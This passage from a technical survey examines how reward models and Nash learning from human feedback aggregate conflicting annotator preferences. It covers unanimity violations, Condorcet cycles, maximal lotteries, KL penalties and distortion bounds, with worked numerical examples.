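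The unanimous preference for d has little influence because c and d are so similar. Raising d until it tied with c would reduce that pair's loss only from 0.72 to 0.69 per vote. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the situation to a limited budget. Disagreement between annotators stops the weights from growing without limit, and the comparisons with the largest feature differences, or in the most common directions, have the most influence on the weights' values. They also show that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure with only one annotator.

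With free scores, d would score well above c. If every pair comes up equally often, d wins 47% of its comparisons with the other three responses and c wins 13%. This ranking holds in general, because anyone who prefers c to a third response also prefers d to it. So d does at least as well as c against every third response, and it also wins their direct comparison.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen with real preferences. They used data from the Habermas machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. In each trial, they fitted linear rewards to the rankings from 500 of these groups, using 768 features from a frozen embedding model. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

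Nasipuri and colleagues also propose a different fit that gives each listed response its own correction on top of its linear score. The corrected scores must respect every unanimous preference and as many majorities as possible. The method minimises the total size of the corrections plus a penalty for pairs that the linear part alone gets wrong. New responses have no correction, so only the linear part can score them. Alone, that part reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majorities. This is a large improvement, but they counted reversals on the same comparisons that they used for fitting, so these rates provide little evidence about new responses.

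### A rule that respects unanimity

Training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency in the linear model, but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. In their proof, a majority prefers a response with features (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) to each of eight others. Each of the eight has one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0, so for any non-zero weights at least one of them scores higher than the majority's favourite. But for each of the eight, there are votes with exactly the same majorities in which all five annotators prefer the favourite to it. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same ranking for those votes, and so violates unanimity.

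Their solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, where Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity:

1. Count how many rivals each response beats by a majority, which is its Copeland score.
2. Consider only the rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
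4. Fill the remaining positions in the same way, without changing the earlier ones.

The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if more than half of the annotators rank it first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. A computer can find the result by solving small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses. In the example, the rule returns a-b-d-c.

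The rule needs only the majority's preference on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample. This seems feasible for majorities, but establishing that nobody in a large population disagrees is much harder. The rule also needs at least one linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues guarantee that one exists by assuming that every annotator's preferences are linear in the known features. Nasipuri and colleagues note that without this assumption, the rule may return nothing.

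A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the listed responses. Helpfulness and safety weights of (1, 0) and (1, −0.02) both produce the ranking a-b-d-c, and the rule does not determine which set developers should use. Suppose the policy writes one response rated 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another rated 11 and 60. All five annotators would prefer the second, but the weights (1, −0.02) give it 9.8 points and the first 10.

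### Do larger models or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy tested whether a more flexible reward function would solve the problem. They kept the annotators linear but allowed the reward to be a polynomial of any fixed degree, and found that training can still violate unanimity. Their construction needs four responses for degree one, eight for degree two and 14 for degree three. They place the responses so that a linear reward already gives the best possible scores, apart from two responses that almost coincide. With that many responses, no other polynomial of the permitted degree produces the same scores, so the extra flexibility has no effect.

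They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers on top of frozen embeddings. In these theorems, the reward function comes first and the responses are then chosen to defeat it. If the dataset is fixed first instead, a flexible enough function can give every listed response its free score, and unanimity holds again on that list.

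Their other approach is to change the data. They first extend unanimity to all possible responses. In the linear model, an annotator's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors. The extended condition therefore requires that whenever every annotator likes a direction x, the reward does too:

if ⟨θᵢ, x⟩ > 0 for every annotator i, then ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0

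Hollender and Kraiczy prove that standard training satisfies this condition if the comparisons cover all directions equally, all the differences have the same length, and at least two annotators have weights in different directions. An annotator's loss then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If θ went against a direction that everyone likes, tilting it towards that direction could reduce its angle to every annotator's weights. This would reduce everyone's loss, so θ could not have been the minimum.

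Equal coverage of directions is not enough if the feature differences vary in length. Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the example, this alone changes the weights to about 2.25 for helpfulness and 0.28 for safety, which puts d ahead of c. Equal coverage is much harder to achieve, because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and many directions may not match any difference between two sensible texts. Hollender and Kraiczy call the setting idealised, and suggest checking real data for imbalances, reweighting comparisons and collecting more where necessary.

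Even ideal data does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure that a reward should satisfy it. If two groups have different weights, the condition requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, so a change in one group's share from 49% to 51% would reverse the result. A compromise between the two groups might be better.

They also prefer to think of the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. This makes unanimity more useful, since a large group of people will rarely agree completely, while one response is quite often better than another on two or three principles.

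### Margins for unseen responses

Dai and Fleisig restated unanimity to cover unseen responses before either of these papers. Their version also covers annotators outside the sample, and includes a margin ε because tiny differences in reward may not matter. If everyone in the population values a more than a′ by over ε, then a must score more than ε higher than a′. With ε = 0, this is essentially the condition on directions above. A positive margin requires the reward and people's utilities to share a scale, which comparisons alone do not provide.

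They define Condorcet consistency in a similar way:

if E[ ⟨θᵢ, a − a′⟩ ] > ε, then f(a) − f(a′) > ε

where E is the average over the population and f is the reward function. Dai and Fleisig write that the average captures the idea of majority preference, but it doesn't. Suppose two people value a one point more than a′, and a third values it five points less. A majority prefers a, but the average difference is −1, so the condition favours a′. In the example with helpfulness and safety, treating the ratings as utilities gives b an average of 35.2 and a an average of 32, although four of the five annotators prefer a.

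The condition is a form of utilitarianism. With ε = 0, it requires the reward to order any two responses by average utility whenever their averages differ. A linear reward that uses the population's average weights satisfies both this condition and unanimity. The goal is reasonable, but ordinary comparisons cannot generally identify average utility. A majority version would instead require f(a) > f(a′) whenever more than half of the population values a more. This is sometimes impossible because majority preferences can form cycles.

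Their third condition, consistency, requires the reward to favour a over a′ if the rule would do so for every sufficiently large subset of the population. Read literally, the condition holds trivially, because the whole population is one of those subsets.

### Learning from a sample of people and questions

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) uses an approach from statistical learning theory. It considers a large, possibly infinite, collection of issues, each with the same number of possible outcomes. Each data point is a randomly drawn issue and one random person's ranking of its outcomes. From this data, an aggregation rule must rank the outcomes of every issue, including those nobody was asked about, and it must choose this set of rankings from a limited class. For a reward model, an issue can be a pair of responses, and the class contains every set of choices that the model's parameters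 can produce.

With two outcomes per issue, Qiu measures quality by the probability that a random person agrees with the rule on a random issue. He proves that agreement in the sample is within ε of agreement in the population, for every member of the class at once and with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled judgements is at least

(c / ε²) · V · ( log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) )

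Here c is a constant and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of issues on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For linear rewards, V is at most the number of features. The data required therefore depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on how many responses a model could write. If developers choose the member of the class that agrees with the most judgements in the sample, its agreement in the population will be within 2ε of the best possible.

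This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of unseen responses, but it guarantees only average agreement. If pairs like c and d make up 1% of the issues, a reward can get them all wrong and lose only one percentage point of agreement. More data does not fully solve this problem. When the issues are all the pairs from a list, maximising agreement is the same as applying what Ge and colleagues call the linear Kemeny rule, which finds the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements. They give an example with 20 responses in which this rule reverses a unanimous preference even though it uses everyone's complete ranking.

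The guarantee also assumes that new issues come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Preference training breaks this assumption by changing which responses the policy writes. Qiu also proves versions of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more outcomes, so sampling does not remove the classical conflicts between axioms.

### Networks that learn their features

In the linear model, features are fixed before training. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a convenient special case, because developers often train the embedding together with the last layer. Joint training could move c and d further apart, or change the features so that a's lead over b no longer depends on safety. The failure is therefore less certain than in the linear model, and no theorem discussed here shows that it must occur in such a network.

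Even a network large enough to fit each listed response separately still uses shared parameters to score all others. If most of its data comes from disputed comparisons in which the more popular response is less safe, it could plausibly learn to penalise safety in new responses, as the linear reward does.

The 2.2% reversal rate comes from frozen features, so it may not hold for a complete reward model. A better test would be to train a complete model on some prompts and count how often it reverses unanimous choices on others. This requires several judgements of the same responses, which most preference datasets lack. Community Alignment has them for many prompts, so it would be a good place to start.

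## Is there always a winning response?

Even if a developer knows exactly how people would compare any two responses, there may be no winning response, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If the list of responses is finite, there is always a probability distribution over them that no other distribution beats, but if the list is infinite, such a distribution may not exist.

### How often a finite list has a winner

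*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often random preferences produce a Condorcet winner. In the simplest version of the model, called impartial culture, each of m annotators independently ranks n responses, and all rankings are equally likely.

With three annotators and three responses, there are 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6%) form a cycle. A list of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate triples, and under impartial culture the rankings of each triple are independent of the others. The probability that none of these triples forms a cycle is therefore (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove that, for three or more annotators, the probability of avoiding cycles falls exponentially with the number of responses.

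A list that contains a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, if one response beats everything in the cycle. The probability of a winner therefore falls more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three annotators and −2/3 for five, and it approaches −1 as an odd number of annotators grows. For even numbers it is −1, because a tie is enough to deny a response its majority. With three annotators, the probability of a winner is 94% for three responses, about 26% for 100, and under 3% for 10,000.

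The general version of the model gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Liu and colleagues prove that the same rates hold if all the weights lie between two fixed bounds. The probability that a winning response exists tends to zero even if a minority of annotators have arbitrary rankings.

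Liu and colleagues also show that, if there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities rank all the responses, and a reward function can score them in that order. A cycle makes this impossible because each response in it would need a higher score than the next, and therefore a higher score than itself. They conclude that reward-based training cannot fully capture human preferences.

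### Are random rankings a good model of text?

This conclusion is too strong, because in their model the cycles come from having few annotators. The probability that a random annotator prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores log λᵢ. A reward model with those scores predicts every preference probability in the population correctly, and only the majorities in a small panel can differ from its predictions.

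For example, let one response have weight 2 and 99 others have weight 1. Two thirds of the population then prefer the first response to any given one of the others. In a panel of three, the majority will often prefer some other response to the first, but in a panel of 1,001, the majority will almost certainly prefer the first to every other. The theorems keep the number of annotators fixed while the list of responses grows, so they describe many responses judged by a few people. Some datasets fit this description, but the theorems do not show that the population has cyclic preferences.

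The fixed bounds on the weights also matter. Suppose one good answer has weight 1,000 and 99 poor ones each have weight 1. Each annotator ranks the good answer first 91% of the time, so with three annotators it is a Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists becomes small only when the number of answers is much larger than the ratio between the weights. That ratio could be very large for a factual question, where one answer is right and most others are wrong.

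The most doubtful assumption for text is that each response's place in a ranking is independent of what it says. Someone who likes one concise answer will probably like others, so 300 responses do not provide 100 independent chances of a cycle. If the responses differ in only one respect, such as length, and each person prefers responses closer to their own ideal length, there is always a winner when the number of people is odd, namely the response closest to the median ideal (up to ties). Liu and colleagues ran simulations, but they drew the rankings from the same random model, so the results support the formula but not its assumptions.

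### Maximal lotteries

When there is no Condorcet winner, a rule can return a distribution instead of a single response. Let M(a, b) be the majority margin of a over b, meaning the number of annotators who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. A maximal lottery is a distribution p whose expected margin against every response is at least zero:

Σ p(a) · M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every b, summed over all a

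The earlier cycle with 23 annotators is easy to solve by hand. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the margins are 1, 3 and 7. Call the three probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. The lottery must exactly tie with every response it uses, because its expected margin against itself is zero and it cannot do worse than tie with any of them. If it uses all three:

- Tying with A requires 7p_C = p_B.
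- Tying with B requires p_A = 3p_C.
- Tying with C requires 3p_B = 7p_A, which follows from the other two.

The probabilities must add up to one, so p_C = 1/11, p_A = 3/11 and p_B = 7/11. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the highest Borda score but a probability of only about 9%.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that every finite list has a maximal lottery. Suppose two players each choose a distribution, and the first player's payoff is the expected margin. Let v be the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee. The players have the same options and opposite payoffs, so the highest the second player can guarantee is also v, and the lowest they can hold the first player to is −v. These two amounts for the first player are equal by the theorem, so v = −v, and v is zero. Some distribution therefore guarantees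 an expected margin of at least zero, which makes it a maximal lottery.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule known to satisfy suitable versions of Arrow's conditions. These lotteries also have the best possible worst-case welfare guarantee in some settings.

Liu and colleagues hope that such methods will preserve minority preferences, since the distribution includes at least three responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner (and no tie). This seems optimistic. In the example of five people and three colours, blue gets 100% of the probability even though two people prefer red. The lottery mixes responses because majorities are cyclic, and a minority's preferred response does not receive probability merely because the minority is large. The mixture also usually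 contains few responses. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which maximal lotteries used fewer than four on average.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to policies. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′). The preference for one policy over another is the average of these probabilities when each policy writes one response:

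P(π ≻ π′) = E[ P(y ≻ y′) ], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case win rate, max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′). At a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither player can do better by changing policy alone, and each wins half the time. For a single prompt and a finite set of responses, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, because a win rate above one half is equivalent to a positive margin. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study this goal for learning from human feedback.

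In standard reward learning, showing green more often can raise red's score above blue's. A preference model avoids this weakness because it estimates the probability that people prefer blue to red, which does not depend on green. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that this holds exactly only for a perfect model, because with limited data the estimates are better for the kinds of response that annotators saw most.

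They also argue that the equilibrium changes more smoothly than the highest-scoring response. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size create a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes changes which response scores highest, but the equilibrium still gives each response a probability near one third. This smoothness depends on the cycle, however. With only two responses, a change in preferences from 51–49 to 49–51 moves all the equilibrium's probability from one response to the other.

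Their algorithm, Nash-MD, finds the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for leaving the base policy. It repeats three steps:

1. Form an opponent by taking a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the base policy.
2. Calculate each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability of each response by exp(η × win rate), where η is the step size, and rescale.

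Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, about 80,000 rounds guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. The bound does not depend on the number of responses, but the proof assumes that each round updates every response's probability exactly. For a language model, they use samples instead of exact updates. The policy generates one response and the opponent another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward.

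The share of the base policy in the opponent can vary. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, a share of zero means that the policy plays against itself, and a share of one means that it trains against a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues tried several shares on a task of summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge:

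| Training method | Win rate against the base policy | Win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Nash, pure self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash, base share 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash, fixed opponent | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Mixing a little of the base policy into the opponent helped, and training against a fixed opponent worked badly. Munos and colleagues say that their comparison with RLHF is not a fair test, because they used different learned models for the two methods and did not tune the settings carefully. The numbers come from one task and an old judge, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

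Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the voting properties more directly in 2025. They trained Gemma 2, a small two-billion-parameter model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons per experiment. When trained on the preferences of the five people in the earlier example, the standard RLHF model named red almost every time and the self-play model named blue. With green removed, both models named blue. When the preferences formed a balanced cycle, the self-play model named each colour about 33% of the time, while the RLHF model always named the same one. These results agree well with the theory, but the model had only three one-word answers to choose from, so they are weak evidence about open-ended text.

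### Different users and an urn

Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, adapts maximal lotteries to what a system knows about each user. He assumes that every user has fixed preferences, and that choices look random only because the system cannot tell some users apart. A policy π chooses a response from a description φ(u) of user u, and the goal is to maximise

min over π′ of P( user u likes π(φ(u)) at least as much as π′(φ(u)) )

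The opponent can also use the description, so each description defines a separate game with its own maximal lottery. If the description reveals which colour each of the five people likes best, two get red and three get blue, but if it reveals nothing, everyone gets blue. Better information about users can therefore matter more to the minority than a better voting rule.

His algorithm builds on a voting process published in 2024. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round, a randomly chosen person picks the alternative they prefer from two random balls, and the other ball is given that label. Occasionally, a ball gets a random label instead, so that no alternative disappears permanently. Under certain technical conditions, the distribution of winners approaches a maximal lottery. Nobody has to compare every pair, and comparisons gradually concentrate on the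 strongest alternatives.

Heymann replaces the urn with a neural network and tests the method on artificial data. When a model supplies its own candidates, blue may vanish from the comparisons and never return. The urn's occasional random labels would prevent this, but they are drawn from a finite list of alternatives, and open-ended text has no such list.

### When the list has no end

Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the alternatives as all strings up to some maximum length. This set is finite, so a maximal lottery exists. Without the length limit, the alternatives could include an endless sequence of responses y₁, y₂, y₃, … in which everyone prefers each response to all the earlier ones, perhaps because each adds one more useful example.

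Every response now loses unanimously to the next, and choosing a response at random doesn't help. For any distribution over responses, there is some number N such that the first N responses have at least 99% of the probability. Response N + 1 then beats a response drawn from that distribution at least 99% of the time. The same argument works for any figure below 100%, so no distribution can guarantee a positive win rate, and the game has no equilibrium.

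A length limit restores the equilibrium by making the last permitted response the winner. The minimax theorem guarantees a winner on every finite list, but here the engineer determines which response wins by setting the limit.

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that an infinite game between two players still has an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- **Compactness.** Each player's set of options is compact. For a set of points in a d-dimensional space, this means that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary.
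- **Continuity.** A small change in either player's option changes the payoffs only slightly.

One proof of the theorem uses a sequence of finite lists that cover the space more and more finely. The game restricted to each list has an equilibrium. Compactness ensures that some of these equilibria approach a limit, and continuity ensures that the limit is an equilibrium of the whole game.

Neither condition is guaranteed for text. The set of strings of unlimited length isn't compact in any useful sense. A bounded region of embedding space can be compact, but some of its points may not correspond to any text. Continuity fails in the linear model from the last section if annotators choose without error. If 70% of them like more detail, a slightly more detailed response wins 70% of the time, however small the difference, while an identical one ties at 50%. Continuity holds if people value similar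 responses similarly and choose almost at random between responses they value almost equally.

Under those conditions, a finite list can also be good enough. Suppose that for every possible response there is a listed one so similar that swapping them changes no preference probability by more than δ. A maximal lottery on the list then wins at least 1/2 − δ of the time against any response. But the list could be very long. Dividing each dimension of a 768-dimensional embedding in two produces about 10²³¹ cells.

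The proportional veto core avoids both conditions. Chooi and colleagues use an approximate version, in which a group needs an extra share ε of the statements to block one. They prove that the statements no group can block always make up at least a share ε of the distribution. In the endless list, these are the top ε of what the model writes. This is a weaker goal than an unbeaten response, but it can always be met.

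### Majority cycles in continuous spaces

Political scientists were studying majority voting over points in a space long before language models existed. In their standard model, each person has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it. In one dimension, the median ideal point wins, as in the example of response length.

When responses vary along even two dimensions, there is usually no winner. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of people whose ideal points all differ, an unbeaten point must be one person's ideal, and the others must form pairs who want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. A tiny change in one person's ideal can break this symmetry.

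Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In the example below, three annotators have ideal points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), where the two numbers could measure a response's formality and detail relative to some reference text. The table gives each annotator's distance from four responses.

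| Response | Annotator at (0, 0) | Annotator at (6, 0) | Annotator at (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, −1) | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| (6, 4) | 7.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| (−5, 4) | 6.4 | 11.7 | 5.4 |

Two of the three annotators prefer each response to the one above it, yet all three prefer the first response to the last. A developer who kept replacing the current response with one that a majority preferred could therefore end up with a response that every annotator likes less than the original.

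These results give a better reason than random rankings do to doubt that open-ended prompts have Condorcet winners, because they allow similar responses to get similar rankings. Winners can still exist, though. If people's ideal points have a perfectly symmetric distribution, such as a normal distribution, its centre beats every other point, and the distribution in a large population may be nearly symmetric.

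A maximal lottery never returns a response y if the list includes a response x that everyone prefers to y, so McKelvey's theorem also doesn't mean that the lottery could return anything. Since x does at least as well as y against every other response and beats y, moving any probability from y to x would improve the lottery. For example, the lottery never returns (−5, 4) from a list that includes (2, 2).

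### The effect of the penalty

Nash learning normally includes a penalty for leaving the base policy, and this changes the existence question. Munos and colleagues subtract β · KL(π ‖ π₀) from one player's win rate and add the opponent's penalty, β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀). They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. At the equilibrium,

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π) / β )

where P(y ≻ π) is the rate at which y beats the equilibrium policy itself.

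*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the equilibrium is unique because the penalty is strictly convex. If two different policies were both equilibria, each would be a best reply to itself and to the other, so both would have the same win rate minus penalty against either one. A policy halfway between them would have the average of their win rates but a penalty below the average of their penalties. It would therefore do better than both against either one, so neither could be a best reply.

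The penalty also creates an equilibrium where there was none. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. In the endless list, a policy therefore can't keep moving its probability towards better and better responses. If no single response is common under the base policy, solving the equation with β = 0.1 gives a new policy that draws 54% of its output from the best 1% of the base policy's responses. With β = 0.01, that share rises to 95%. As β approaches zero, the probability keeps moving up the list without settling.

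The same bound limits the policy to responses that the base policy can give. With β = 0.1, a response that the base policy gives once in a million times can reach a probability of at most 2.2%, even if everyone prefers it to every other response. A response that the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero. The penalty also makes the rule follow majorities less closely. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, and the base policy gives both equally often, the majority's favourite gets a probability of 73% when β = 0.1, whereas a maximal lottery would give it 100%.

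## How much welfare can be lost?

Preference probabilities do not determine average utility, so a developer who knows all of them exactly can still choose a response with much lower average utility than another on the list. Distortion measures how large this loss can be.

### The same choices from different people

Suppose each person i values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y′ with probability

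Pᵢ(y ≻ y′) = σ( η · ( uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′) ) )

Each person now has their own Bradley–Terry model, and η measures how consistently people choose. At η = 0 they choose at random, and at η = 4.6 they pick a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 about 99% of the time. People choose at random between responses they value equally at any η.

Here are two populations of ten people, both with η = 4.6:

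| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1: one person | 1 | 0 |
| Population 1: the other nine | 0 | 0.048 |
| Population 1: average | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| Population 2: one person | 0 | 1 |
| Population 2: the other nine | 0.048 | 0 |
| Population 2: average | 0.043 | 0.10 |

In the first population, one person picks a 99% of the time and the other nine pick it 45% of the time, so a random person picks it 50% of the time. The second population is the first with a and b swapped, so it also splits 50–50. The two populations produce identical data, but a is more than twice as good as b in the first and less than half as good in the second.

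This happens because σ is nonlinear. A utility difference of 1 is 21 times as large as a difference of 0.048, but it moves the choice probability only nine times as far from one half. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same ambiguity arises for every nonlinear link between utilities and choices.

### Distortion and the length of the list

Let U(π) be the average utility of policy π across the population. The distortion of a rule is the worst case, over all populations, of

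(highest attainable average utility) / U(the policy the rule chooses)

A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 4 means the policy it finds always has at least a quarter of the best average utility.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced this measure in 2006 for voters who rank alternatives without error. Such rankings contain no information about how strongly anyone feels, and the loss can be total. Suppose three people have different favourites but all rank x second:

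| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | b | c |
| Second choice | x | x | x |
| Third choice | b | c | a |
| Fourth choice | c | a | b |

Here x beats each of the others by two to one and also has the highest Borda score. But if each person values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, x is worth nothing to anybody. Borda and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner therefore have infinite distortion.

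Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Under this assumption, with m alternatives, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of order m², and the best rule that returns a lottery has a distortion of order √m. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) reports that without this assumption, no deterministic rule has a finite distortion, and with many voters the best lottery ignores the votes and picks an alternative uniformly at random.

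These bounds are of little use for open-ended text. √m is 100 for a list of 10,000 responses, but 10⁵⁰ for the 10¹⁰⁰ sensible strings in the earlier estimate.

### Why noisy choices reveal intensity

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, avoid the dependence on m by assuming that people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. In the three-person example, two people would choose x and a about equally often, while the third would nearly always choose a. So a would win about 66% of comparisons with x, instead of losing two to one.

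The noise also helps the low-income students in the college admissions example. Suppose an answer about the Pell Grant is worth 1 to the 20% who need it and 0 to everyone else, while another answer is worth 0.05 to the other 80% and 0 to the low-income students. If everyone chose without error, the Pell Grant answer would lose by 80 to 20. With η = 4.6, the low-income students choose it 99% of the time and the others choose it 44% of the time, so it wins 55% of the comparisons. Its average utility is also higher, at 0.20 against 0.04.

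The general argument replaces the curve with straight lines. For any two responses,

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η · ( U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y) ), where ℓ = ( σ(η) − 1/2 ) / η

σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. The inequality holds for each person's utilities. Its right side is linear in those utilities, so it also holds for the averages, and for policies as well as single responses.

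The bound for Nash learning follows in one step. Without a penalty, the Nash policy π wins at least half the time against every other policy, including the policy π* with the highest average utility. So 0 ≤ U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π*), which gives

U(π*) / U(π) ≤ K, where K = 1/(4ℓ) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

The proof for standard reward learning has to use the inequality twice, because the Borda winner is only guaranteed to do well against the comparison distribution, not against π* directly. Using it twice gives a bound of K².

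| η | Picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, K | Standard training, at most K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

These bounds do not depend on the length of the list. For large η, K is close to η/2, while the distortion of standard training is between about η and η²/4.

If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a loss factor below K for long lists. The proof extends the ten-person example. One person in ten values a single response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all the others at 0.048. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no rule can do better than picking at random, which on a long list will almost certainly miss the response the minority values. The loss is a factor of 2.3, and it approaches K as the minority gets smaller.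 If people make several comparisons each, the bound still applies to any rule that picks a response with probability at most 1/m when that response loses to every other. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

### What the bounds leave out

Distortion rises with η because very consistent choices give almost as little information about how strong preferences are as error-free rankings do. Noisier annotators therefore give a better guarantee in the limit of infinite data, but developers need more comparisons to benefit from it.

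The list also matters for the amount of data. The error bound that Gölz and colleagues give for n single comparisons includes a term proportional to

(1 / (η · μ_min)) · √( log(mnη⁰) / n )

where μ_min is the probability of the response that comes up least often.

This guarantee is for Nash learning, where the logarithm does not contain η. For standard training, the logarithm contains η and the factor in front has η² instead of η. Since μ_min is at most 1/m, both guarantees require the number of comparisons to grow faster than m², which is feasible for ten responses but not for everything a model could write. Gölz and colleagues set aside the problem of predicting preferences that nobody has expressed.

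The bounds also depend heavily on the assumption about noise, which treats every consistent choice as a strong preference. Someone who always picks the shorter answer but barely cares would look the same as someone for whom length is essential. Because the bounds assume the same η for everybody, careful annotators would count for more than careless ones.

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If we halve every utility, add 0.5, and double η to keep the choices the same, the distortion in the ten-person example falls from 2.3 to about 1.05.

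### Standard training near a base policy

The results so far don't restrict the policy, but Gölz and colleagues also study training that keeps it near a base policy. They limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy instead of penalizing it with weight β. The two approaches are equivalent in that a policy trained with the penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence. The fair benchmark is then the best policy within the same limit.

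Nash learning keeps its bound of K, because the proof needs only that no permitted policy beats the chosen one. Standard training can do exponentially worse as η grows. An example with 100 people and η = 4.6 shows how:

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Let c make up 98% of the comparison distribution, and a and b 1% each. Response b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c only 4.4% of the time, because the four people who love b choose it reliably. Response a beats b 69% of the time, but the two are rarely compared. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a.

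This would not matter if the policy could produce c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. It matters if the base policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. Under a divergence limit of log 2, training can put nearly all the probability on either a or b, and it puts it on b. The average utility is then 0.04 when 0.19 was possible, which is lower by a factor of 4.8. Nash learning would put nearly all the probability on a.

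With η = 10, a similar example loses a factor of 500 in welfare, but c must appear more than 20,000 times as often as a or b. Even the milder example is quite artificial. b's fitted score is only 0.034 higher than a's, so a penalty with β = 0.1 would raise b's share only from 50% to about 58%. The same penalty would multiply the odds of c by about 10¹³, so c would remain unlikely only if the base policy produced it less than about once in 10¹³ responses.

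### The reply from Oko and colleagues

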